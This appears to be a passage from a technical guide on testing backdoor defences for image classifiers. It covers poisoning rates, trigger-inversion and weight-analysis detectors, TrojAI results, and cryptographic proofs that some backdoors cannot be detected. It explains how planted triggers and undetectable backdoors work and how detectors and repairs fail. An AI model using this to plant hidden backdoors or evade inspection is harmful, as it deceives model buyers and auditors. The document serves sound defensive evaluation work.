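| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | About 1,280 | 0.1% | About 6,400 |

A clean-label attack such as Narcissus can alter only images from the target class, so its poisoning rate cannot exceed 1% on CIFAR-100 or about 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. The lowest rate in the study by Abad and colleagues, 0.5%, would require all the images from five ImageNet classes. They therefore could not run Narcissus at the other attacks' rates on ImageNet-1K, and tested it at fewer rates than the others.

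Averages can be misleading when some attacks can't reach every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR under Neural Attention Distillation fell from 33.2% to 20.5% as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5%, and under PDB it fell from 36.7% to 22.0%. The extra poison may have made the backdoors easier to remove. But Narcissus, which is hard to defend against, can't reach 5%, so part of the fall may come from its absence from the average at that rate.

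A clean-label poisoning rate has no single correct equivalent on a larger dataset. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 25 images on CIFAR-10, which is 0.05% of the dataset and 0.5% of the target class. On ImageNet-1K, 0.05% of the dataset would be 640 images, while 0.5% of the target class would be about six. A tester should report the number of altered images and both percentages. When comparing defences across datasets, it makes more sense to match attacks by their ASR without a defence than by their poisoning rates.

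Dirty-label attacks with one target add images to the target class. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, about 2,500 relabelled images join the 5,000 real ones, so the class grows by half. On ImageNet-1K, about 64,000 join 1,280, making the class about 50 times its normal size. The data's owner could spot this by counting labels.

Even a poisoning rate of 0.5% gives the ImageNet target class five poisoned images for every clean one. This can undermine a defence's assumptions. Activation clustering, for example, splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned, but here the smaller cluster would contain the clean images. A defence that fails under these conditions might still work against an attacker who poisons fewer images to avoid notice.

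### When "large-scale" means something smaller

Many papers that claim large-scale results use Tiny-ImageNet or a subset of ImageNet. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes Tiny-ImageNet as large-scale. Its defence, HARVEY, trains a model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible, uses that model to identify poisoned images, and trains a new model on the rest. On Tiny-ImageNet, HARVEY kept ASR at or below 0.48% against six attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy.

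Even this moderate increase in scale changed the results of rival methods. Under Anti-Backdoor Learning, the ASR of the Blended attack was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% on Tiny-ImageNet. Under CBD, it fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Zhao and Wressnegger also switched from ResNet18 to the larger ResNet34, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

HARVEY's clean-label test on Tiny-ImageNet shows how a small class can make a result look better than it is. The attack altered all 500 images of the target class, and HARVEY removed 99% of them, which left about five. A model trained on the remaining data would rarely predict that class, so the reported ASR of 0.00% is unsurprising. Losing one class in 200 lowers average accuracy by at most half a point, which is too little to detect from the reported 57.4%. A tester could avoid this problem by poisoning only part of the class and reporting that class's accuracy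 separately.

An ImageNet subset can also contradict the claim it is meant to support. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, repair a model by switching off some of its internal channels. Their method learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and keep the normal behaviour, together with an inverse mask that should do the reverse. To check whether it scales, they used the ten-class subset ImageNette. They conclude that the results closely match those on the smaller datasets. For BadNets, they do not:

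| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10: ASR after repair | Traffic signs: ASR after repair | Tiny-ImageNet: ASR after repair | ImageNette: ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 2.5% | 14.6% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 0.9% | 11.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63.0% |

The method carried over to ImageNette for the two other attacks, with ASR below 5%. But it left most of the BadNets backdoor in place, even though BadNets is usually among the easiest attacks to remove.

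ImageNette tests a defence on larger photographs but not on more classes. The number of classes also affects how much clean data a repair seems to need. A hundred images per class is 1,000 images in total on ImageNette and 100,000 on ImageNet-1K.

### An attack designed for 1,000 classes

Some attacks can only be tested properly with many classes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own faint trigger, so an attacker can choose any output. They make the triggers of similar classes work in similar ways, so that images poisoned for one class also help the model learn the triggers of similar classes. This avoids poisoning hundreds of images for every class, which would alter a large part of the dataset.

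Lin and colleagues use a public ResNet-18 to measure which classes resemble each other. They link similar classes in a graph and train a second network on it to produce all 1,000 triggers together. The training rewards triggers that push the public model towards the intended class and penalises those that are too visible. The attacker then adds the triggers to a few images and changes those images' labels.

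The table shows results for two victim networks trained on the poisoned data. The last two columns give the ROC-AUC of two input filters, STRIP and IBD-PSC, in separating triggered images from clean ones.

| Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | ASR on ResNet-18 | ASR on a vision transformer | STRIP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 72.0% | 5.1% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.39% | 85.8% | 57.7% | 0.37 | 0.75 |
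| 8 | 0.62% | 93.8% | 75.4% | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but its detailed results give an ASR of 72.0% at 0.16%. This is still a strong result for two images per class, as an earlier attack of the same kind reached only 0.4%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%, the same as for a clean model. Two extra images in a class of 1,280 would not stand out in a count of labels.

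Lin and colleagues tested three repair methods, including fine-tuning, using 1% of ImageNet-1K (about 12,800 images) as clean data and allowing accuracy to fall by at most 2%. The methods lowered the attack success rate by only 4 to 8 points. A stronger repair might have removed more of the backdoor but reduced accuracy further.

The main results don't include a test of the same triggers on a clean model. Lin and colleagues computed the triggers to fool an ordinary ResNet-18, so it is unclear how much of the 72.0% comes from the poisoning.

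Most of the filters' ROC-AUC values are below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. STRIP's value of 0.31 means that it scores a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one only 31% of the time, so it responds to the trigger, but in the wrong direction. STRIP relies on predictions for triggered images staying fixed when the images are disturbed. A faint trigger may be easy to disrupt, and those predictions would then change more than predictions for clean images.

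Reversing STRIP's scores would raise 0.31 to 0.69, but a defender would have to know in advance that the scores needed reversing. For IBD-PSC, reversal would help with two poisoned images per class (0.27 would become 0.73) but hurt with five (0.75 would become 0.25). A value far below 0.5 can also come from a programming error that swaps the two groups. Running the filter on a standard attack such as BadNets in the same setup would help rule this out.

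### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The choice of network can change a result as much as the choice of dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger tested the training defence D-ST against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.01% with ResNet18 and 99.97% with WRN16-1, a much smaller network. They attribute this weakness to the smaller network's limited capacity, because D-ST has to learn the normal task well before it can separate clean images from poisoned ones.

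Defences can also perform differently on vision transformers. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. Many defences performed worst on ViT-B/16 in those experiments, but on ImageNet-1K, Metasift achieved one of its best results with the same network. Testing a transformer on one dataset and a convolutional network on another would not show how results depend on the combination of architecture and dataset.

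Some defences can't run on a transformer without changes. Three of the pruning methods in BackdoorBench rely on batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks have but standard vision transformers lack. Dunnett and colleagues adapted their own method by masking parts of the transformer's internal representation instead of convolutional channels. On traffic signs, the adapted version reduced ASR to below 7% for BadNets and almost to zero for another attack, but left it at 67% to 73% for the Input-Aware attack.

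The attacks' success also depends on the network. Without a defence, Blended had an ASR of 37% to 51% on the three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 99% on ViT-B/16. The attack by Lin and colleagues worked better on convolutional networks than on the transformer, because they had computed its triggers on a convolutional network. Their transformer had a clean accuracy of only about 61%, compared with 82% for the ViT-B/16 that Abad and colleagues used on the same dataset. Results from such a weak model may not apply to the transformers people use in practice.

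### A rule for choosing

The dataset and network should follow from the claim under test, with others added to check the setup and explain failures.

1. Start with data and a network that match the intended use in the number of classes, images per class, image size and colour. The hospital needs greyscale scans at full size. Abad and colleagues included MNIST partly because medical images are often greyscale, and one detector, Unicorn, could not process it without modification. But tiny pictures of digits reveal little else about X-rays.
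2. Run CIFAR-10 with a ResNet to check that the attack and defence code reproduces published results. Success there is a reason to continue testing, not evidence about larger models.
3. For a general claim about large-scale image classification, use all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. This can be costly, especially for methods that search for a trigger in every class. If a defence fails, smaller datasets can help find the reason: ImageNette has large photographs but few classes, and CIFAR-100 has many classes but small images.
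4. Use at least one convolutional network and one vision transformer on every dataset from steps 1 and 3. Both should reach normal clean accuracy, and the attack should work on both before any defence is applied.
5. Choose poisoning rates by counting images. For each attack, report how many images it altered, what share of the target class they make up and how large that class became.
6. State the largest dataset and the types of network on which the defence both kept accuracy and stopped the attack. A defence that has only succeeded on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNets should be described in those terms.

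## Testing detectors that judge whether a model is backdoored

A model detector gives one answer per model, so a tester has to measure its error rates on a model pool, a set of trained models, some with planted backdoors and some without. The results can depend as much on the pool as on the detector. In TrojAI, one detector ranked the models in two pools almost perfectly but did little better than chance on a third.

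Most detectors use trigger inversion or weight analysis. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the network's weights, usually without running the network on any images.

### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, treats each class in turn as the possible target. For a class *t*, it searches for a mask *m*, which sets how strongly to change each pixel, and a pattern *p* to put there. An image *x* then becomes

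(1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*,

and the search adjusts *m* and *p* to minimise

error in sending the altered images to class *t* + λ × size of the mask.

The error is low when the pattern makes the model classify every image as class *t*. The mask term keeps the altered area small, and λ balances this term against the error.

A large enough patch can push images into almost any class. In a backdoored model, a small patch is enough for the target class, because the network has learned a shortcut to it. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patch sizes needed for each class and flags the model if one is abnormally small. This works well for patch triggers, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can miss triggers that cover the whole image, such as those of Blended and WaNet.

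Both steps get harder with more classes. A detector has to run ten searches on a CIFAR-10 model and 1,000 on an ImageNet-1K model. If each search took one minute, the CIFAR-10 model would take ten minutes and the ImageNet-1K model almost 17 hours. Some backdoors affect only images from one source class, and a detector that looks for these has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000.

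More classes produce more false outliers. Suppose a detector flags a model if any class has a mask more than two standard deviations smaller than average, and mask sizes in clean models follow a normal distribution. Each class in a clean model then has a 2.3% chance of being a false outlier. A clean ten-class model has 0.23 false outliers on average, and if the classes are independent, the detector flags about one such model in five. A clean 1,000-class model has about 23 on average, so the detector flags practically every one.

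A threshold of 3.5 standard deviations would bring the average number of clean classes flagged, out of 1,000, back to about 0.23, but it could also make the detector miss real triggers. If masks in clean models averaged 100 pixels with a standard deviation of 30, the threshold would be −5 pixels, and the detector could never flag anything because mask sizes are never negative. For the same reason, real mask sizes can't be exactly normally distributed. It is safer to set the threshold using clean models with as many classes as the model under test.

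Several methods shorten the search. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, which works on one class at a time and usually picks classes whose candidate trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and a similar method. Its choices are partly random, so it can return to classes that seem unpromising, which at first can include the true target. In one TrojAI model, the target class's candidate trigger was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation.

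The search takes even longer for object detectors, because the network proposes many boxes in each image and a trigger could affect any of them. In one TrojAI round, scanners had ten minutes per model. Neural Cleanse and other existing scanners needed 50 hours on average, while ODSCAN, which was designed for object detectors, took a few hundred seconds. A test without a time limit would not have shown this difference. ODSCAN first picks the class pairs most likely to be involved in an attack, then gradually narrows the search to the most promising boxes.

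### Weight analysis

A weight-analysis detector is usually a classifier trained on models instead of images. It reduces each model in a labelled training pool to a list of features, such as the average, spread and extremes of the weights in each layer. It then learns which features separate backdoored models from clean ones. Checking a new model is then fast, but a buyer such as the hospital would need a training pool of models similar to its own.

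Some methods depend less on a pool. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger works on every image, the classifier has to assign a much wider range of internal features to the target class than to the others, and the weights in that class's row often have an unusually large sum. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, used a standard statistical test to check whether one row sum was an outlier. A pool can improve this check by showing how much row sums vary in clean models.

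Weight analysis only gives a suspicion score. Trigger inversion also produces a candidate trigger, which the buyer can try on other images.

Weight analysis is easier if all the models in a pool started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the detector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. A backdoor makes up a noticeable part of that small difference. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights and end up with very different weights, so the detector has no shared starting weights to subtract.

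A further problem is that comparing weights position by position is almost meaningless for two networks trained from scratch. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network does, so neurons that do the same job are usually in different positions in the two networks. Fine-tuned copies of a network mostly keep its original order.

Reese and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a simple linear classifier the weights either in their original positions or sorted by size within each layer's arrays. Sorting removes the effect of neuron order. The table shows the classifier's ROC-AUC.

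| Models | Starting point | Original positions | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, synthetic street scenes | Pretrained network | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, synthetic street scenes | Pretrained network | 0.98 | 0.81 |

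Sorting helped with models trained from scratch and hurt with fine-tuned ones, where position carries useful information. The evidence for the loss is weaker than for the gain, because another result for the same street-scene round gives 0.99 with sorting. A ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 was an exception, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 with or without sorting.

The models in a pool should therefore be trained the same way as the model the buyer will receive. A pool of fine-tuned copies of a public network is appropriate if the hospital's vendor fine-tuned that network, but it would make weight analysis look better than it is if the vendor trained its own network from scratch.

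### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI started in 2020 and ran its tests in rounds, each with a new pool of models. Its testers, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models in all. Most of the image classifiers recognised artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the triggers were coloured polygons or filters that changed the colours of the whole image.

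The testers made some triggers work only on one source class, in one position or in one colour. To teach a network these conditions, they also put the trigger on images where it should have no effect and kept those images' correct labels. These backdoors are hard to detect with a method that assumes one pattern will send every image to the target class.

The testers split each pool into training, test and holdout models. They published the training models so teams could develop detectors, and NIST kept the test and holdout models on its own machines. Teams submitted each detector as a container, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the containers in virtual machines with no network access. This sequestered test prevented teams from examining the test models by hand or helping a detector while it ran. Official submissions also had to include a way to retrain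 the detector on new models, so others could use it after the competition.

Teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their scores. Over many submissions, a team could tune its detector to the test models without seeing them, so the testers used the holdout models to check for this. In later rounds the testers published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage methods that work for users with little data.

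#### From cross-entropy to ROC-AUC

At first, TrojAI ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a model a probability *p* of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln *p* for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 at *p* = 0.9, 6.9 at *p* = 0.999 and infinite at *p* = 1. A buyer who rejects every model with *p* above 0.5 would wrongly reject the clean model in all three cases.

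The early detectors often put models on the correct side of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. In the August 2020 round, one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but its average penalty was 6.19. A detector that always answered 0.5 would have had a penalty of 0.69. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1.

TrojAI then made ROC-AUC its main measure. This encouraged teams to work on separating clean models from backdoored ones, but it no longer rewarded calibration, because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A test for buyers should also report calibration.

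### What the TrojAI rounds found

In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. The table compares the best reported results of the two methods in three later rounds.

| Round | Training models | Network types | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
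| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The linear classifier described above produced the 0.96 and 0.99 scores, but its best version reached only 0.56 in February 2023. The August 2022 models came from one dataset and two network types, which, according to the ODSCAN paper, favoured classifiers trained on example models. The February 2023 round used several datasets and more network types, so many differences between its models had nothing to do with backdoors. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop, because the models in both object-detection rounds started from pretrained networks.

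Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models when similar reference models were available. In a large network with a simple task, a backdoor can be spread over many weights that the task hardly needs. Detectors also needed substantial changes to work on a different kind of task, such as language instead of images.

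The September 2022 models had between 10 and 120 classes, so that round's results don't show how either method would perform on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

#### Detectors that fitted their pool too closely

The testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Many worked only on the round they were built for. One detector from December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

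All three pools contained image classifiers made by the same testers. A buyer's model would probably differ more from any public pool than these pools differed from each other, so a test should include at least one pool that the detector's developers didn't use.

For the February 2021 round, the testers also compared detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models and better on the others, which suggests that it relied less on peculiarities of the training set. For the teams examined, test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores, so repeated submissions had apparently not allowed them to tune their detectors to the test set.

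### Natural trojans

Some models that nobody has attacked still have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A network might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they usually stand on, so grass would make it more likely to label an image "cow". Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* gives an example from ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label the picture "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to images of other classes makes them more likely to be classified as deer.

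A detector that finds the tennis ball has found a real way to control the model, but a test would normally count this as a false positive because nobody planted the trigger. Whether it should count as one depends on what the detector is claimed to do. A buyer who wants to know if a supplier is dishonest needs to tell natural triggers from planted ones, while a carmaker worried about stickers on road signs should care about both. When a detector flags a clean model, testers can serve both buyers by trying the recovered trigger on fresh images and reporting working triggers separately from other false alarms.

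Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, tries to recognise natural triggers. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that turns images of class A into class B. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of internal neurons that distinguishes the two classes, meaning that swapping their activity between images of A and B also swaps the model's predictions. It then finds the neurons that distinguish ordinary images of A from the same images with the pattern. If the two sets overlap heavily, the pattern probably resembles ordinary features of class B, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, the check could also dismiss a planted trigger that resembles the target class, so the test panel should include such attacks.

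A backdoor can be indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature in the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes an experiment in which computer-generated hats were pasted onto ImageNet pictures of cats and the labels were left unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other images as cats if they contained a hat. Someone inspecting the dataset would see correctly labelled cats in hats, which could also have occurred by chance.

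Every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. The paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. It defines a feature's strength as how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. If *g*(*k*) is the average output after training on *k* images with the feature, its strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). To illustrate this, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a CIFAR-10 set in which 1% of the images had a red square.

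One objection to the method is that an attacker could plant a weaker trigger, or that an honest dataset could contain a very strong natural feature. The paper's answer is that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to single out the planted one. That answer suits a buyer who cares about how the model behaves, but not one who wants to identify an attacker. The method also needs the training data, so a buyer who has only the finished model can't use it.

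### Mystery shopping

Some attackers deliberately use natural images as triggers. In a semantic backdoor, the attacker labels a whole category of unrelated images as one class, such as pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse", so there is no small pattern for trigger inversion to find.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test companies that train models for customers. A consumer-protection authority poses as a customer and asks the company to train a model on a dataset the authority supplies, using a known training procedure. The authority also trains its own clean and backdoored models in the same way. If the company's model behaves too differently from the clean ones, the authority concludes that it is backdoored.

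To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same images and measures how much their class scores differ. The choice of images matters. Besides real images and random noise, Berta and colleagues used "inverted" images, which they computed from the suspect model. The model confidently assigns these images to a class, but their internal features differ from those of real images in that class. For a model with fruit and vegetables hidden in its "horse" class, some of the inverted "horse" images looked like fruit.

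The study measures detection with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models flagged plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1. Each pool had 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, so a J of 0.86 means 26 correct verdicts out of 28, and a J of 0.07 means 15.

| Images used for the comparison | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Imagewoof (dog breeds) | VGGFace2 (faces) |
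|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Altered to fool the model | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Test images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.43 |

Detection using inverted images was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 but about chance on faces. Berta and colleagues suggest this may be because the face models weren't adversarially trained, that is, trained on images altered to fool the model. But the CIFAR-10 models in this comparison weren't either, so that can't be the whole explanation. The face task also had 100 classes instead of ten, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the image type.

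Training images worked much better on faces, with a J of 0.71, but did poorly on dog breeds. The authority could use its own pool to choose the best images for each task. It would then need new models to confirm the choice, because 0.71 is the best of five results on the same 28 models.

On CIFAR-10, random noise separated the backdoored models from the clean ones almost as well as real images did, even though it contains no fruit or other backdoor images. The backdoored models had been trained on extra pictures, while the clean ones differed only in their random starting points, so the method may partly detect any change in the training data, harmless or not. Clean models trained with harmless extra images would test this. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also look guilty if it cut training short to save money.

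They also tested the case where a company knows the method and trains its backdoored model to imitate a clean model's scores on ordinary images. Both sides used adversarial training on Imagenette, and the authority had 180 models, including some with this adaptive attack. On a mixture of ordinary and adaptive backdoors, J was 0.72 with inverted images and 0.48 with test images. K-Arm scored 0, as expected for a method that looks for small triggers. Inverted images therefore worked best against an adaptive attacker, although they had failed on faces.

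Mystery shopping tests a company rather than a particular product. The hospital couldn't use it on the model it bought, because it lacks the vendor's training data and can't build matching models. A company that recognises the test can also pass it by training the test model without a backdoor.

### What the proofs rule out

A good score on a pool applies only to backdoors like those in the pool. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first of the proofs mentioned earlier, that an attacker can hide some backdoors from any efficient inspection. In that paper, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

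Their broadest result is that an attacker can backdoor any classifier without being detected by an auditor who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures, codes that are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The modified model treats part of each input as a signature for the rest. Ordinary images never carry a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on every image the auditor can produce. Someone with the key can control the output by slightly changing an image to add a valid signature.

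The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. The result matters to the hospital if its contract gives it access only to the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights.

Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights is harder. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, such an auditor can run every test that uses only outputs and can inspect the model's internals as well. For this case, the 2022 proofs cover only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer and random weights in that layer. One of them classifies an input *x* by the sign of

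Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)),

where the *gᵢ* are random and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The attacker draws the *gᵢ* from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret pattern to *x* reverses the sign of the cosines and therefore the classification. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof for the other network type relies on a different unproven assumption, about the difficulty of finding a faint structure hidden in random data.

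In both cases the attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. An auditor who checked the data and the training code would not find the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to a wider range of networks by using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this method is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the clean models in the proof must contain obfuscated programs. Choudhary and colleagues extend the guarantee to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their result relies on an unproven hardness assumption and compares the backdoored model with a clean model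 plus random noise.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 construction based on lattices. Its backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no extra power, because an outsider without the secret pattern can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model at least as well. Their own construction does give the attacker an advantage that outsiders can't match, and even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell backdoored models from clean ones. But this advantage is the ability to find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which doesn't amount to making the model assign any image to a chosen class. The construction also requires a fixed, random first layer, so the proof doesn't apply to ordinary ResNets, which train theirs.

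Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier, though they describe this as showing that detection is impossible. They think poisoning alone is probably not enough to make a backdoor undetectable, because existing defences already find statistical traces of it.

The proofs also leave open the possibility of removing a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues call for more research on this approach, and Reese and colleagues cite the Goldwasser paper as evidence that it could be practical. TrojAI later added rounds for repairing models, which were scored separately.

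## Testing defences that clean data, repair models or filter inputs

The defences in this section produce a cleaned dataset, a changed model or a corrected prediction, whereas detectors only flag suspected attacks. Tests of these defences therefore have to measure how much of the backdoor remains and how much the defence has reduced ordinary performance.

### Data cleaning

Anyone testing a cleaning method should report the share of clean images it deletes from every class, or at least from the worst-affected one. Many cleaning methods look for unusual images, and images of rare classes are often unusual. Suppose the carmaker has 100,000 images of road signs, and the contractor has mislabelled 1,000 of them to plant a backdoor. A cleaning method deletes 950 of the poisoned images and 2,000 clean ones, so it misses 5% of the poison and loses about 2% of the clean data. If the deletions include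 240 of the 300 images of a rare sign, a model trained on the remaining data will have only 60 images from which to learn that sign.

The 50 missed images may be enough for some attacks but not others. Narcissus needed only 25 on CIFAR-10. As with the label audits, the tester has to train a new model on the remaining data, then measure its ASR and its accuracy in each class.

Comparing the result with two other models makes it easier to interpret. One is trained on the data with exactly the poisoned images removed, which is the best any cleaning method could do. The other is trained after deleting 2,950 images at random, which shows how much of the change comes from having less data. Training each model several times reduces the effect of chance. The same measures can be used for Metasift, the method that worked on ImageNet-1K, although it selects images to keep rather than delete.

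### Fidelity, TrojAI's score for repair

TrojAI didn't cover data cleaning, but it ran rounds for what it called mitigation, which includes model repair. It ranked the entries by a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Fidelity is the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that it kept. If a repair lowers ASR from 95% to 10% and clean accuracy from 76% to 72%, Fidelity is (85/95) × (72/76) ≈ 0.85.

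Very different repairs of the same model can have this score:

| ASR after repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of ASR removed | Share of accuracy kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0% | 64.4% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 14.5% | 76% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

If a clean model has an ASR of 1%, none of these repairs would meet the hospital's claim, which allows an ASR up to 2 points above the clean model's and an accuracy loss of up to 1 point. The single score doesn't show which limit a repair exceeded.

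Fidelity also has no clean-model baseline, so a repair that matched a clean model's ASR of 10% would still get only 0.89 for the first factor. Triggered images classified into wrong classes other than the target don't affect the score. However, fidelity scores ruined models more sensibly than BackdoorBench's effectiveness rate does. Its two factors are multiplied, so a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 10% scores at most 0.11.

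### The image-repair round

In the image round of June 2024, NIST gave each team's program a model without saying whether it had a backdoor. The program returned a modified model, sometimes with extra steps to run on each input, and NIST tested the result on clean and triggered images that the team had never seen. Reese and colleagues report results for one team, from SRI International, and for a simple baseline that prunes weights.

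SRI's method, PSMA, does not change the suspect model's weights. It compares the model's internal responses to an incoming image with its responses to 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the internal responses so that the model can still give the right answer.

| Method | ASR, backdoored models | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
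|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting responses | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The 0.94 figure is consistent with the other columns if Fidelity is averaged equally over clean and backdoored models and if ASR and accuracy were close to 100% beforehand. The same assumptions also reproduce the other two scores.

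A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so TrojAI set the first factor to 1 for clean models. A program that did nothing would score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every backdoored one, or 0.5 on average. Weight pruning scored 0.52, barely better than doing nothing. Testers can avoid this confusion by reporting scores for clean and backdoored models separately.

PSMA achieved its result with training data that a hospital does not have. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign models from an earlier round, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered images for each model.

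### Why a low ASR can be superficial

Abad and colleagues found that new trigger patterns could still fool repaired models. Two studies from 2024 examined the same weakness in other ways.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. They trained it for five more passes over 1,000 images, most of them clean. The triggered images numbered less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor, which would be under 25 for a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. Models repaired with two of the best methods, ANP (pruning) and FST (fine-tuning), regained average attack success rates (ASR) of about 82% and 85%. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so the few triggered images weren't enough to plant a new backdoor.

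The researchers also made an ideal repair by fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and rose only to 2.2% after the extra training. A defender would need to know the trigger to repair a model this way, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible.

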